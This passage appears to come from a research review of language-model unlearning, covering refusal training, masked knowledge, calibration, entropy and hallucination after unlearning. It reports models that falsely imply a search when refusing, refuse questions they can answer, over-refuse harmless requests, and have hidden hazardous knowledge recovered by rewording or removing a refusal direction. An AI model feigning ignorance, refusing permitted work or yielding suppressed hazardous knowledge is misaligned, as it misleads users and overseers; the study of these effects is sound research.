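This rate is high partly because Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. The choice of model and subject probably matters too. Sun and colleagues assume that a modern instruction-tuned model already declines when it has no answer. If Llama already did this for unfamiliar names, flattening its predictions may have been enough to make it refuse, while Zephyr may not have done the same for questions about viruses. The refusals also weren't entirely honest, since "I couldn't find any information" implies a search that never took place.

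### The "I don't know" option

Multiple-choice tests seem to make it easier to measure how often a model admits ignorance. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", and counted how often each model chose it. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it far more often than models trained with the other methods, but those two methods had also badly damaged the models.

To test whether the models were responding to the meaning of option E, "I don't know", Gu and colleagues replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that chooses E to admit ignorance should stop choosing it after this change. The second model, when trained with NPO, chose "I don't know" on 71.01% of the questions and the sentence about California on 71.12%. It was therefore favoring the letter E or avoiding the other four letters. Not all methods in the family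 produced this preference. With gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, E was chosen on under 1% of the questions in both versions. These results are consistent with a forget loss that lowers the probability of the right answer without specifying what should replace it.

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options so that the extra one could appear anywhere from A to E. NPO's selection rates dropped to 19.24% for "I don't know" and 17.65% for the irrelevant sentence, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options.

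The other methods also did poorly on the shuffled test. The original model chose "I don't know" on 9.87% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence on 3.69%, so it clearly preferred the option that made sense. The rates were 18.32% and 15.51% after RMU, and 22.36% and 19.61% after "I don't know" training. All the unlearned models chose "I don't know" only one to three percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence. The figures for "I don't know" training are odd, because this model still knew most of the answers. It may have lost the ability to handle the format, since its instruction-following score had fallen from 99% to 26.6%.

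### Masked knowledge

On the second model, "I don't know" training raised the rejection rate from 5.92% to 15.01%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. If the training had removed the knowledge, accuracy would have fallen towards 25%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was masked, and found the same pattern on Zephyr.

The model probably does refuse questions it can answer, but these two totals don't prove it. The original model got 29% of the questions wrong, and in principle all of the refusals could be on questions the model never could answer, which would make them honest. Ruling this out requires comparing the two formats question by question. Still, such a complete overlap would be surprising, because the training attaches a refusal to every forget-set question, whether or not the model knows the answer.

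A stronger test is to ask the same question again without allowing refusal. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* with models that process both images and text, using invented people with photographs and biographies. A model steered towards refusal seemed to have forgotten these people, but when it had to choose one of four options, it was right 45.83% of the time.

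*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible but wrong place if an attacker removed the refusals. Asking in a different format immediately produced the right answer. The same study found a similar difference between formats after RMU, which counts against Gu and colleagues' view that RMU erases its target. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) supports their view. Its measure of knowledge in a model's internal states fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after RMU, close to the 0.35 scored by items the model never knew. But RMU scrambles internal states, which might defeat the measure without removing the knowledge.

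Obfuscation also leaves knowledge behind, and Sun and colleagues examined this further with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau or in Geneva. The WHP+ model answered yes to every question about a person it was meant to forget, whether or not yes was correct. Across different training settings, the better this method kept facts out of open answers, the more often the model answered yes (a correlation of 0.84). The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions averaged 36.7% but varied widely between people. It was 18% for one pair of people and 72% for another, the latter above the original model's 49%.

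The model with flattened predictions came closer to ignorance. On questions with five options, it assigned each option a probability of about 0.20 and had an accuracy of 18.9%, so it was guessing and was almost perfectly calibrated. Before training, its average entropy on these questions was 0.18 nats, which implies an average confidence of at least 82%, but its accuracy was 74%. This kind of suppression therefore improved calibration on the forgotten content itself.

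The yes-or-no test gave a less clear result. When forced to answer, the flattened model chose yes for 78% of the true statements and 58% to 66% of the false ones. The gap may be a trace of the original knowledge, but there were only 23 true statements. Accuracy on other questions drawn from the same Wikipedia pages also fell, from 76.7% to 63.2%, a bigger loss than under WHP+.

Pushing the right answer down too far can also reveal it, because if the right option is always the least likely, an attacker can pick whichever option the model ranks last. Chen and colleagues call this problem anti-knowledge, and they require that the right answer's rank carry no usable information. Their method combines an NPO-style penalty on the words that give the answer with training that copies refusals from a frozen version of the model instructed to treat the information as unavailable. Afterwards, the right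 option's average rank among four was 2.63, compared with 2.5 for random ranking. The best rule of the form "always pick the option in rank k" was right 30% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

Most of the suppression in Chen and colleagues' experiments depended on combining the penalty with the copied refusals. When refusal was not allowed, accuracy was 15.83% with both parts, 50.00% with the copied refusals alone and 58.33% with the penalty alone. The penalty alone suppressed the knowledge less than the copied refusals alone did, which doesn't fit neatly with the paper's description of the penalty as the part that removes knowledge and the copied refusals as the part that shapes behavior.

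### ReVa

Gu and colleagues' remedy starts from a model that has already undergone RMU. They wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They prompted the model to admit ignorance, recorded its internal states just before each reply, and averaged them to get a "refusal" direction for each layer. They then trained the model again using RMU's loss, with this direction in place of the random vector. Training works best at layer 18 of 32 and takes about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training.

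ReVa and "I don't know" training produced similar numbers of first refusals when applied after RMU. When asked again, the model stood by about 75% of its refusals after ReVa, compared with 41% after "I don't know" training. The scoring weakens this comparison, because the follow-up is a yes-or-no question and a "yes" counts as standing by the refusal. A model that tends to say yes will score well, and one that says "no" will score badly even if it reveals nothing.

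A trained refusal reflects self-knowledge if the model refuses because it can't retrieve an answer. In that case, its refusals should depend on whether the knowledge is there. Otherwise, it may have learned only to recognize a topic and attach a phrase to it. One result favors the first explanation. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to a model that had not undergone RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.73% and the rejection rate was only 2.43%. The same training led to frequent refusals only in a model that could no longer answer. The refusals also did not spread much to other subjects, as the number of general-knowledge questions answered correctly was 1,592, against 1,591 for the original model.

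But RMU moves the model's states on all hazardous text towards one point, and a later layer could learn to turn that unusual state into a refusal without estimating what the model knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. Refusal training produced a refusal rate of 82% on false answers whose internal states differed clearly from those of true recall, but only 33% on false answers whose states resembled them. The model learned to refuse where its states were easy to tell apart, rather than wherever it was wrong.

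The multiple-choice results also count against self-knowledge, since a model aware of its ignorance should show it in both formats. The ReVa model was right on 30.56% of the biology questions, not much better than guessing, but it seldom chose "I don't know". Gu and colleagues give two figures for how often it did, 7.18% in their main results and 3.18% in a more detailed table. In that table it chose the irrelevant sentence slightly more often, on 3.50% of the questions.

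ReVa's effect also fades with repeated questioning. In a longer test with five rounds of reworded questions, the rejection rate fell from 63.98% to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and 25.49%. Each round removed roughly a fifth of the remaining refusals, with no sign of levelling off. Gu and colleagues fairly describe ReVa as slowing the decline of honest behavior. On balance, ReVa seems to make the model claim ignorance more consistently, and the claim happens to be true because RMU was applied first. A better test would reteach the model a few of the forgotten facts and check whether it stopped refusing only the questions about them.

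Admitting ignorance is also a demanding standard, because even models that have never learned a fact don't reliably say so. In one example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), the reference model answered a question about one of TOFU's invented authors with meaningless repetition.

### Does entropy rise or fall?

Gu and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token in each multiple-choice reply, which decides the option. Entropy fell sharply under gradient ascent and NPO. The models gave very high scores to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, and so became extremely certain of nonsensical outputs. By contrast, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) report that existing unlearning methods typically raise entropy on forgotten knowledge, and they use this as one argument for their own entropy term.

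The two experiments differ in several ways, as the table shows. RWKU is a test set of facts about well-known people. The gradient ascent figures in Gu and colleagues' column come from the version with ordinary training on the retain set.

| | Gu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Well-known people (RWKU) |
| Tokens measured | First token of the reply | Tokens that carry the fact |
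| MMLU score, before and after gradient ascent | 58.5, 42.6 | 63.3, 63.5 |
| MMLU score, before and after NPO | 58.5, 43.7 | 63.3, 62.8 |
| Reported change in entropy | Sharp fall | Rise |

The two experiments probably differ mainly in how strongly the models were trained. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent had little effect. The model's score for reproducing the true answers fell only from 76.9 to 68.4, and it still said that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. Gu and colleagues' models had broken down after gradient ascent or NPO. They followed 0% of instructions and answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly instead of 1,591. Four of these models scored exactly 53, which suggests 53 is a floor set by the scoring and not a measure of remaining knowledge.

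Entropy can rise early in training and fall later, so light and heavy training should push it in different directions. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that penalizing a token tends to raise entropy if the token is likely and to lower it if the token is already unlikely. The earlier gradient ascent calculations show the same pattern. The step that cut the right answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.60 raised entropy from 0.87 to 1.00 nats, while the step that began with that probability at 0.01 lowered entropy.

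The same amount of suppression can also leave entropy low or high, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes the two extremes for a full vocabulary. If the right token has a probability of 0.01 in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy is 0.06 nats when all the remaining probability is on one wrong token and 10.3 nats when it is spread evenly over all the wrong tokens.

Results also depend on when training stops. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* notes that researchers usually limit gradient ascent to a few passes through the data. Gu and colleagues downloaded gradient-ascent and NPO models that had already been trained, so someone else had chosen the stopping point. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on MUSE, a second test set, gradient ascent reduced the model's usefulness score from 71.0 to 0.0. But they report entropy only for RWKU, so their statement about existing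 methods doesn't cover a model this badly damaged, where a collapse is most likely.

NPO's breakdown is harder to explain, because its loss is meant to prevent it. The loss shrinks to zero as the answer becomes much less likely than in the original model, so Gu and colleagues are wrong to argue that it grows without limit. Their measurements are still valid, but the breakdown must have another cause, perhaps long training or a small β, which weakens the loss's protection.

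Entropy measurements of the same model could disagree if they were taken at different tokens. A damaged model that starts every reply with the same rare token has very low entropy at that position, whatever it would predict for the name of a virus. Xu and colleagues measured entropy where the fact itself would appear, and the original model averaged 1.42 for memorized facts and 3.96 for invented ones. A damaged model may never reach that point, so its entropy there would reveal little about how it behaves.

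The two findings are therefore compatible. Moderate training probably raises entropy where the fact would appear, and excessive training makes the model certain of something irrelevant. Measuring both positions at intervals during a single training run would test this explanation, but neither group did this.

Developers sometimes want lower entropy instead. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a version of NPO that lowers entropy to concentrate the model's output and make unwanted answers rarer. The concern is that users can ask the same question many times. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.25, ten independent samples will include it at least once 94% of the time, though the user would still need a way to tell it from the wrong answers.

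### Limits of short factual questions

In nearly all of these experiments, the model only has to give a single fact, such as a birthplace, a name or the right choice from a few options. Misusing biology takes a long series of steps and the judgment to notice when one has failed. A model might therefore help with planning or troubleshooting even if it can't pick the right option, or be of little practical use even if it can. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of hazardous questions.

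Short questions are also a poor test of how convincing an invention is, because choosing the wrong letter is different from writing two pages of false laboratory instructions in an assured tone. A long answer may be mostly right but give one wrong temperature or dose, which a single entropy figure or a search for "I don't know" would miss. The program that Gu and colleagues used counts "I'm not sure, but probably X" as a refusal because of its opening words, even though it gives an answer. None of these studies compared the models' own ratings of their confidence in false answers with accuracy. The experiments show that unlearned models often answer when they should admit ignorance, but not how sure the models claim to be of those answers.

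## Experiments on content that was not targeted: calibration and fabrication

Lowering a model's confidence on one subject changes weights that it also uses for other subjects. Confidence and accuracy on those subjects may then fall together, leaving a model that knows less but is still calibrated. If accuracy falls further than confidence, the model becomes overconfident on them. Most unlearning papers report only accuracy on the retain set, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

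### Calibration on the retained authors

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, measured both. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then made it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them using gradient ascent, NPO, DPO or gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They gave each question four answer options and took the softmax probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They also trained reference models on the retained authors alone.

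The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the retained authors, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all authors | 0.040 (68.3%) | 0.040 (68.7%) | 0.039 (69.4%) |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.047 (66.3%) | 0.032 (69.3%) | 0.038 (63.9%) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.032 (57.9%) | 0.108 (51.9%) | 0.209 (23.5%) |
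| Gradient difference | 0.026 (59.1%) | 0.100 (51.1%) | 0.133 (47.6%) |
| NPO | 0.029 (58.2%) | 0.083 (54.0%) | 0.101 (52.7%) |
| DPO | 0.033 (56.9%) | 0.046 (50.7%) | 0.052 (48.3%) |

After the model forgets 10% of the authors, the three methods other than DPO have between two and a half and five and a half times the original model's calibration error. The abstract reports that calibration error stays similarly low after unlearning, which is true when the model forgets 1% of the authors and roughly true of DPO throughout. The number of confidence groups doesn't explain the rise, since gradient ascent's ECE is 0.209 whether Shukla and Modi use 10, 20, 33 or 100 groups. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the three retrained models differ from each other by only 0.015.

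A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its ECE. The original model in the 10% experiment was right 69.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.039, so its average confidence was between 65.5% and 73.3%. After gradient ascent, it was at most 44.4%. The same calculation shows that all twelve unlearned models had lower average confidence on the retained authors than the original model did, so the suppression had spread well beyond the authors it targeted.

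After 1% forgetting, confidence and accuracy both fell by about ten points, so ECE stayed low and the model's confidence was still a reliable guide to its accuracy. After 10% forgetting with gradient ascent, accuracy fell further than confidence. The model was right 23.5% of the time, slightly less often than by guessing, and confidence in the top option of four can't be below 25%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore almost certainly overconfidence, with an average confidence of around 44%.

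DPO did less well on Brier score than on ECE. Shukla and Modi add up the squared errors over all four options, so the score runs from 0 to 2, and assigning 25% to every option gets 0.75. After 10% forgetting, the score rose from the original model's 0.410 to 0.601 with NPO, 0.648 with DPO, 0.689 with gradient difference and 0.841 with gradient ascent. DPO had half the ECE of NPO but a worse Brier score, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but its predictions were less useful. The model trained with gradient ascent scored worse than it would have by assigning equal probabilities.

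The unlearning in the larger experiments was hardly selective, which limits how far these results apply to other experiments. After 10% forgetting, accuracy with gradient difference was 47.4% on the forgotten authors and 47.6% on the retained ones. With NPO, it was 53.4% and 52.7%. With DPO, the model did slightly better on the forgotten authors than on the retained ones. These models had become worse at questions about TOFU authors in general. A method that kept accuracy on the retain set might keep calibration there too, but this experiment can't show that.

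The retrained model correctly answered 58.6% of the questions about authors it had never seen. Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. For example, one asks how a writer's family background influences his books on parenting, and only the right option mentions "nurturing and caring". All four methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten authors below the retrained model's, so they suppressed more than the knowledge that came from the forget set.

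### Do unlearned models rely on worse cues?

Shukla and Modi also argue that a calibrated model may be right for bad reasons. They adapt a three-step measure of shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to go with a label in a particular dataset. The measure comes from *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), which studied five older language models, including BERT, on eight text classification tasks.

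1. A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributed to the chosen answer. It moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the real question and adds up each word's effect on the answer's score. The ten words with the largest effects go on one list.
2. A second list contains the words most closely associated with each answer label across the dataset. The association between word w and label y is p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y)), and the top 5% of words for each label qualify.
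3. If any word appears on both lists, the prediction counts as relying on a shortcut.

On the parenting question, the DPO model chose the right answer, but the measure flagged it because "does" and "about" were on both lists.

After 10% forgetting, the share of flagged predictions on the retained authors rose from 85.0% to 92.5% for all four methods. Shukla and Modi take this as evidence that unlearning increases reliance on shortcuts while calibration error stays low. But the share also rose to 90.0% in the retrained model, which had undergone no unlearning. After 5% forgetting, the retrained model's share was 92.5%, higher than the unlearned models' 87.5% to 90.0%. After 1% forgetting, its share was equal to that of gradient ascent and higher than those of the other three methods.

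All the reported shares are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each comes from 40 predictions. If so, the difference between 92.5% and 90.0% is a single prediction. The results for the forgotten authors support the claim somewhat better. After 10% forgetting, the unlearned models' shares were 90.0% to 95.0%, against 82.5% for the retrained model. But after 5% forgetting, the retrained model's share was 97.5%, and no unlearned model exceeded that.

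The measure also flags too much to be very informative. Even before training on TOFU, the model had a share of 80% on the retained authors. The association formula favors common words, and with ten words to match, most questions will contain at least one that qualifies. Bihani and Rayz used only the three most influential words, and their labels had a meaning, so "awesome" is a real cue that a review is positive. In Shukla and Modi's experiment, the labels are the letters A to D and the options are in random order, so "does" can predict the right letter only by coincidence.

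Shukla and Modi say that the measure is comparative and that changing the thresholds doesn't alter the ranking of the models. They also divide each model's F1 score (a measure related to accuracy) by its shortcut share, but the results printed for 10% forgetting don't match that formula. The original model should score about 0.82 on the retained authors, but the table gives 0.431. Their general point is sound, because ECE compares confidence with outcomes and doesn't measure the reasons for a model's answers, but the evidence that unlearning makes those reasons worse is weak.

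### How much damage does ordinary training do?

Any further training can damage what a model already knows. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on TOFU's author profiles using ordinary fine-tuning, with no unlearning afterwards. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points, and the Brier score rose by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1.

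Much of that rise could come from the loss of accuracy, without any change in confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 90% on every answer. When an answer changes from right to wrong, its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81. If 13.9% of answers change this way, the Brier score rises by 0.11, about three quarters of the observed change.

With a gentler training schedule, which Prashant and colleagues call FINCH, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score still rose by 9.1. The loss of accuracy can't explain most of that rise, so the model's stated confidence must also have become less accurate. Shukla and Modi, as well as Ye and colleagues, used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for unlearning. When Prashant and colleagues trained only such adapters, the Brier score rose by 14.9 points, so they did not protect calibration either. The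 smallest rise, 1.9 points, came from a method that skips difficult tokens and taught the model almost nothing about the authors.

These figures can't be subtracted from Shukla and Modi's to find the effect of suppression, because the models, the questions and the kind of confidence all differ. Training on TOFU can also improve calibration on TOFU while damaging it elsewhere. In Shukla and Modi's experiment, it reduced the ECE on the retained authors from above 0.5 to 0.04. The fairest comparison in that experiment is with the retrained model, which had the same kind of training without the suppression. After 10% forgetting, its ECE was 0.038, while three of the methods had ECEs of 0.101 to 0.209. This suggests that the suppression step caused most of those three methods' calibration error on TOFU questions.

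It is unknown how much of a model's miscalibration on other subjects is due to suppression, because Shukla and Modi tested only questions about TOFU authors, and Prashant and colleagues did no unlearning. A model trained on TOFU may also be badly calibrated on general questions before unlearning begins. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that the training needed to set up TOFU and MUSE substantially reduces a model's ability to follow instructions, so they chose WMDP for their comparison. WMDP needs no such training because it tests knowledge the model already has. Unlearning on WMDP is also closer to what a developer removing hazardous knowledge would do.

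Prashant and colleagues also provide a bound that helps explain why suppression could do more damage than ordinary training. Let η be the learning rate and L the loss on the current batch of training examples. The increase in the loss on old material from one training step is at most

C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof has two parts. A small change in the weights can change the probability of an old answer only in proportion to its size, plus a smaller squared term. The size of the change depends on the gradient, which is at most a constant times √L. FINCH follows directly from this, setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to √L so that the main term stays constant.

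The argument depends on the size of the step, not its direction, so it also applies to gradient ascent. The bound tightens in ordinary training because L falls, but it loosens in gradient ascent because L rises, and the gradient stays large instead of shrinking. Late steps of gradient ascent can therefore do as much harm as the first steps of learning something new. This fits the sharp rise in calibration error between 1% and 10% forgetting, if the larger forget set meant more training steps. It also fits the lower calibration error of NPO, which shrinks the late steps.

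The bound is only an upper limit. Its proof assumes plain gradient descent with weights that stay within a fixed range, but the experiments used a different optimizer. The bound also concerns the loss on old material, which combines lost accuracy and poor calibration in a single number.

### Fabrication on unrelated questions

Poor calibration matters more if the model also starts to make things up. Ye and colleagues looked for "hallucination spillover", an increase in false answers on subjects unrelated to the forget set. They trained models to forget RWKU's public figures and tested them on HaluEval, a large collection of general questions with factual and hallucinated answers. The table gives the share of results free of hallucination and the accuracy on RWKU's retain set.

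| Training | Llama3-8B, free of hallucination | Llama3-8B, retain accuracy | Mistral-7B, free of hallucination | Mistral-7B, retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 0.921 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.650 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.574 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.918 | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.684 |
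| DPO towards false passages | 0.449 | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.371 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.590 |
| AltPO (several false answers) | 0.454 | 0.528 | 0.566 | 0.455 |

Gradient ascent and NPO, which only make the original answer less likely, reduced the hallucination-free rate by 2.4 to 5.1 points. Ye and colleagues call these changes negligible, which slightly understates them, but they are small compared with the effect of training on false answers. That training reduced the rate by 25 to 33 points on Llama3-8B and by 11 to 48 points on Mistral-7B.

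A model that has lost knowledge will give more wrong answers anyway, so the extra hallucinations could reflect general damage. But in Mistral-7B, gradient ascent and counterfactual tuning reduced retain accuracy by nearly the same amount, 24.1 and 23.5 points, while the share of answers free of hallucination fell by 4.7 points after gradient ascent and by 11.3 after counterfactual tuning. Stronger suppression is also a less likely explanation for the difference, because counterfactual tuning was less effective at forgetting. This supports Ye and colleagues' claim that training a model to give false answers on one subject leads it to give them on others, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

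Some of the spillover may come from learning unfamiliar material, whether or not it is false. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B about TOFU's invented authors, its HaluEval score fell by 9.8 points, even though the training did not contradict anything the model had already learned. The scores aren't directly comparable with Ye and colleagues', since Prashant and colleagues had the model identify the hallucinated response in a pair. Still, the result suggests adding a control to Ye and colleagues' comparison, by training on the same number of passages of true but unfamiliar facts. The losses on Llama3-8B are large enough that training on false answers probably contributes to them too.

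Contradictions in the false training data don't seem to be the cause. When Ye and colleagues replaced contradictory passages with consistent ones, the forgetting became more effective but the model didn't become more truthful. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA hardly changed, from 0.510 to 0.513, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 0.475 to 0.441.

Ye and colleagues also report the rise in hallucination per unit of forgetting. For Llama3-8B, two of the printed ratios don't match those calculated from the paper's tables. The paper prints 0.499 for DPO towards false passages and 1.235 for counterfactual tuning, but the tables give about 0.47 and 1.09. The methods rank the same either way.

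None of these scores measure the models' confidence in their false answers. A model could get the same scores whether it hedged all of its fabrications or none of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models' confidence would have warned anyone that an answer was false.

### Refusals that spread

The two refusal methods appear to make Llama3-8B much more truthful. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be an artefact of over-refusal, in which the model starts to decline harmless questions. A refusal contains no false statement, so it can count as free of hallucination even when the original model would have answered correctly.

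A rough calculation shows that this artefact could account for the whole improvement. The original model hallucinated in 29.2% of cases. If it refused 49% of the questions at random and otherwise behaved as before, the share of its responses without hallucination would rise to 0.851, the score after refusal training. Refusing 72% would raise it to 0.918, the score after DPO towards refusals.

Ye and colleagues report that the refusal methods lost retain accuracy mainly on direct questions, and much less on fill-in-the-blank sentences. If the whole loss fell on direct questions, and the two formats started with equal accuracy and count equally, the models would have stopped answering about 39% of direct questions correctly after refusal training and 50% after DPO. Those losses are large, but not quite large enough for random refusal to explain the gains. Some refusals may have replaced false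 answers, which would be an improvement. To distinguish that improvement from the effect of random refusal, researchers would need to report how often each model refused and how often it hallucinated when it answered.

The results on Mistral-7B weaken any claim that refusal training reduces fabrication. The same two refusal methods lowered the share of outputs free of hallucination by 5.5 and 10.4 points, more than gradient ascent or NPO did. Ye and colleagues say that refusal methods generally don't increase hallucination, but only one of their two models supports this.

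Some ways of teaching refusal do less harm to other answers. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "No idea" on the forget set and to reproduce the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Of the methods they compared on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, theirs kept the quality of general answers closest to the original model's. The model gave none of the forgotten facts, even when they reworded the questions. Frequent refusals of harmless requests would probably have lowered the measured quality of its general answers.

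Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, differs from ordinary refusal training in how hard it pushes at the start. Let q be the probability of the next token of the refusal. Ordinary training pushes on the token scores with a total force of 2(1 − q), and JensUn with a force of

q × (1 − q) × log((1 + q) / q)

Before training, a refusal to an ordinary factual question is very unlikely. If q is 0.001, the force is about 2.0 in ordinary training and 0.007 in JensUn. The retain loss starts at zero in both because the model has not yet changed. Ordinary refusal training therefore begins with large changes that the retain loss does not yet oppose. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, this caused the quality of general answers to drop early and never recover.

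Fan and colleagues found something similar when they compared two ways of teaching refusal. "I don't know" training with Yuan and colleagues' extra loss, which was meant to stop refusals from spreading, harmed general abilities markedly more than DPO did. They attribute this to its stricter requirements for the exact wording of the refusal. Starting with a little DPO and then switching to the other method reduced the harm. Because they tried this with only one pair of methods, they treat it as a clue to the mechanism and don't recommend it in general.

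Methods that act on internal states can also cause refusals outside the targeted content. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a version of representation misdirection that pushes states on the forget set along a refusal direction, calculated from the difference between harmless and harmful instructions. The model then began to refuse harmless instructions. When the same direction was removed instead, the model stopped refusing harmful ones. A random direction, as in RMU, had little effect on refusals of either kind of instruction.

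That result seems to conflict with the experiments on ReVa, Gu and colleagues' remedy, which also uses a refusal direction but did not change the number of correct general-knowledge answers. However, ReVa's direction represents not knowing an answer, while the one in *Beyond Forgetting* separates forbidden requests from permitted ones. Gu and colleagues also applied theirs to a model that RMU had already altered. Either difference could explain why refusals spread in one case and not the other, as could the difference between testing general knowledge and testing instructions.

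### Open-ended answers, neighboring topics and larger models

Shukla and Modi measured calibration only on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the four options are rescaled to add up to one. Rescaling can hide the fact that the model scores other tokens far above all four options, even tokens that lead to malformed text. Fan and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP questions after NPO. The letters A to D all had similarly low scores, while tokens that led to malformed text had much higher ones. In one example, the model picked a wrong letter when given options, as if it had merely forgotten the fact, but repeated a meaningless string when asked the same question without them.

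Suppose such a model gives the four letters only 1% of its total probability. After rescaling, it might choose option B with 30% confidence and be right 30% of the time, which is perfect calibration. But in free use it would almost always produce something else, often with great certainty. A model in Shukla and Modi's experiment could behave this way and still have a low calibration error. Shukla and Modi list the restriction to multiple choice as a limitation.

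Fan and colleagues found that NPO and related methods damaged general abilities much more on open-ended tests, which used instructions and arithmetic problems, than on multiple-choice tests. They describe NPO's multiple-choice results as comparable to RMU's, but they report an MMLU score of 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, with almost the same accuracy on WMDP. Methods that act on internal states preserved more of the model's abilities in both formats.

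In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) examined free-form answers to TOFU questions. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned all of TOFU's invented authors and made it forget five of them. They then checked its accuracy on other invented authors, real authors and world facts.

| Training | Other invented authors | Real authors and world facts |
|---|---|---|
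| Before unlearning (approximate) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained authors | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| NPO with ordinary training on retained authors | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Without a retain loss, the damage was severe everywhere. With one, gradient ascent left the other invented authors, whom the retain loss covered, almost untouched, but accuracy still fell by about 16 points on real authors and world facts, which were outside the retain set. A good calibration score on the retain set may likewise be a poor guide to calibration on everything else, which is most of what people ask a model. The choice of retain loss also mattered. When Tan and colleagues replaced ordinary training with a penalty on drifting from the original predictions, gradient ascent's accuracy on the other invented authors was only 0.24.

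Damage may also depend on the language of the question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was unlearned in one language, its performance on the retain set could fall in that language, while changes in other languages were generally small and followed no clear pattern. An English calibration test could therefore miss a problem in a model unlearned in Russian. Forgetting carried over between languages more strongly than this damage did.

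All of these measurements come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) applies unlearning to Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, but it reports calibration only as a preparatory step for deciding which facts each model knows. On 200 test statements, half true and half false, the ECE was 0.144 for Qwen and 0.077 for Gemma. Dividing the scores by a fitted temperature of 1.6 lowered Qwen's ECE to 0.062, while a temperature of 1.3 lowered Gemma's only to 0.075.

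This kind of rescaling might repair some of the calibration error that unlearning causes, if the error is similar across subjects. A single temperature raises or lowers a model's confidence on every subject together, so it can't correct a model that has become overconfident about history and underconfident about chemistry. It also can't restore lost knowledge. A high enough temperature would bring every confidence in Shukla and Modi's gradient ascent model down to about 25% and nearly eliminate the ECE, but its answers would still be guesses.

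## Readings of internal states: does induced uncertainty look like real ignorance?

Most of the measurements so far came from a model's outputs. A probe reads the internal states instead, and might distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that training has made unsure of it, if the two conditions look different enough inside the network.

### What a probe learns

To train a probe, researchers ask the model a set of questions, record its internal state h at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The simplest kind of probe is a single linear layer:

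q = σ(w · h + b)

Here q is the estimated chance that the answer is right, σ is the logistic function, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that minimize the average of −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q), and does not change the language model.

If the probe works on new questions, the states contain information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract, though the model may not use it. A probe may learn little from easy questions. If the model gets 95% of the training questions right, a probe that outputs 95% for everything has a fairly low loss, and it will still output 95% on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

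AUROC is therefore useful alongside ECE. It is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Making a model unsure on purpose

Training a probe requires examples of failure, and strong models now fail on few of the questions available to researchers. To get around this, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, lower the confidence of a copy of the model on easy questions. They train a probe on the copy, then use it on the original model with hard questions.

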